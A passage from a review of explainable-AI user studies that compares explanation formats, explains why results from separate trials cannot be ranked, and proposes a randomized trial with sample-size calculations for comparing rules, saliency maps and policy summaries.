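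A comparison of formats is fairer when each gives the same information. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) presented one agent's policy as a decision tree, as text or as a program. People who saw the tree correctly predicted about 1.2 more of the agent's actions than people who saw text, although they preferred to use text. People with little computing experience instead predicted about two more actions correctly with a modified version of the text than with the tree. The best format may therefore depend on the reader, and an average over a mixed group can hide this.

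Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do*, found that three formats of explanation helped people by similar amounts. Their 213 participants adjusted an imaginary egg-cooking machine with up to six settings, such as the egg's mass and the altitude. A program recommended values, and people had five attempts to correct them. The explanations showed which settings to adjust and which to leave alone, as a bar chart, a list of rules or a short text. With each format, people succeeded more often and needed fewer attempts than with the recommended values alone.

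This is encouraging for anyone choosing a format, but the explanations were simple instructions that people could read while they worked. Nobody had to remember them or work out what they implied for a new case. With roughly 70 people per format, the trial could also have missed differences smaller than about half a standard deviation.

### Why separate results can't be ranked

Direct comparisons are scarce, and results from separate trials are a poor substitute. Students' scores rose by about 50 percentage points after they read Metagol's rules in the chemistry experiment and by 11 points after they saw LIME's explanations of income records, but this doesn't mean that rules are four or five times as good.

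The chemistry students had to apply a concept that the rules defined completely, while the students in the other trial had to predict the output of a network that LIME describes only roughly. The two groups also had different backgrounds, and the chemistry students' courses had prepared them to read logic programs.

The baselines differed too. The chemistry students began at 25% and could have gained 75 points, while the students with LIME began at 71% and could have gained only 29. The improvement was 66% of the possible gain for rules and 38% for LIME. Comparing separate groups of students, instead of the same students before and after, gives a gain of only 37 points for rules, or 49% of the possible gain. Together, these two changes in measurement reduce the ratio between the gains from more than four to one to 1.3 to one.

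The kind of explanation that helps more with one question can even help less with another. Hase and Bansal's students predicted a network's answers about people's incomes, and LIME helped them much more than prototypes, which explain an answer by showing a similar case. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), people judged incomes themselves with an AI's help. They were right 60.6% of the time with feature-based explanations and 71.1% of the time with similar examples, compared with 61.1% for people who had no AI. The methods and participants also differed between the studies, so the change of question may not fully explain the reversal.

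*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey that found that the results of trials with people often disagree across measures such as trust, understanding and task performance.

### A trial that would compare all three

A brief literature search found no trial that tests learned rules, a post-hoc interpretation and a policy summary on the same task. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) comes fairly close, though it did not include learned rules. It asked people to identify which of four goals a Ms. Pac-Man agent was pursuing, using a saliency map, a text description or one of two methods that explain what the agent predicts will happen.

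The Island Game, the disguised version of noughts and crosses, would suit a three-way trial. It has only a few thousand positions, so researchers can check what an agent does in every one. They could train a network to play well apart from one known weakness, such as overlooking one of the eight winning combinations. People would then need to know about the agent as well as the game to predict its moves.

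All three explanations should describe this one agent. Otherwise the rules might come from a better player than the film does, and people might learn more from them for that reason alone. An ILP system could learn rules from the network's moves, and the researchers could check that the rules choose the same move as the network in every position. These rules would be a surrogate for the network, though, unlike the built-in rules of a program such as MIPlain. To test built-in rules, the researchers would need two machines and could use only positions where both make the same move.

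The researchers would randomly assign people to four groups:

| Group | What people study |
| --- | --- |
| Self-learning | A random sample of positions, with the agent's moves and their results |
| Rules | The same positions, with the learned rules in plain English |
| Saliency maps | The same positions, with a map over each |
| Policy summary | Positions chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, with the agent's moves and their results |

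The first three groups would see the same positions, so any benefit from rules or maps could not come from better examples. The fourth group would see different positions because a policy summary offers a choice of which positions to show. Everyone would step through boards on the same kind of screen, which avoids comparing videos with still pictures, a problem that complicated the trials of reward bars.

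Every group should also have the same total study time, for example 15 minutes, and anyone who finished the explanation early could go back to the positions. Some students in Anderson and colleagues' trial ran out of time, which suggests that a strict limit can put long explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers should therefore run a pilot to find a limit that nearly everyone can meet, and record how long people spend on each part.

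Everyone would play some positions before studying. After studying, they would take two tests on new positions with the explanations hidden. In one they would choose the best move, and in the other they would predict the agent's move, with the order of the tests varied between people. Half the positions should be ones the agent gets wrong, so that the two tests have different answers there. A week later, people would take both tests again with fresh positions, to measure how much they retained.

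The number of people depends on the size of the effect that the researchers want to detect. Let d be the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the two-sided 5% level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

people. With a small correction, that is 64 per group for d = 0.5 and 176 for d = 0.3, or 256 and 704 people in total. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, these effects are 10 and 6 points. The smaller one is probably more realistic for a comparison between two explanations that both help.

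Comparing each explanation with self-learning takes three statistical tests, and dividing the 5% significance level by three raises the required sample sizes to about 86 and 235 people per group. Comparing the explanations with each other as well would raise them further. The researchers should also decide in advance which score matters most, since giving participants two tests on two occasions creates four chances to find a difference by luck. If one person in five doesn't come back after a week, the researchers would need to recruit a quarter more people to keep the same power for the retention test.

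If scores on the early test have a correlation of 0.5 with the later ones, adjusting for them cuts the required sample by a quarter, from 64 to 48 per group. Giving everyone every explanation would require even fewer people. Boggess and colleagues did this, having the same 20 people use both kinds of team summary. But in a trial of learning, people will still remember what the first explanation taught them when they see the second.

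A trial with one agent and one film would also reveal little about other agents. The researchers could train perhaps eight agents with different weaknesses and split the participants in each group among them. The analysis would then have to account for differences between agents as well as between people, which would probably require a larger sample. Huber and colleagues had about 33 people per group, and van der Waa and colleagues had about 15.
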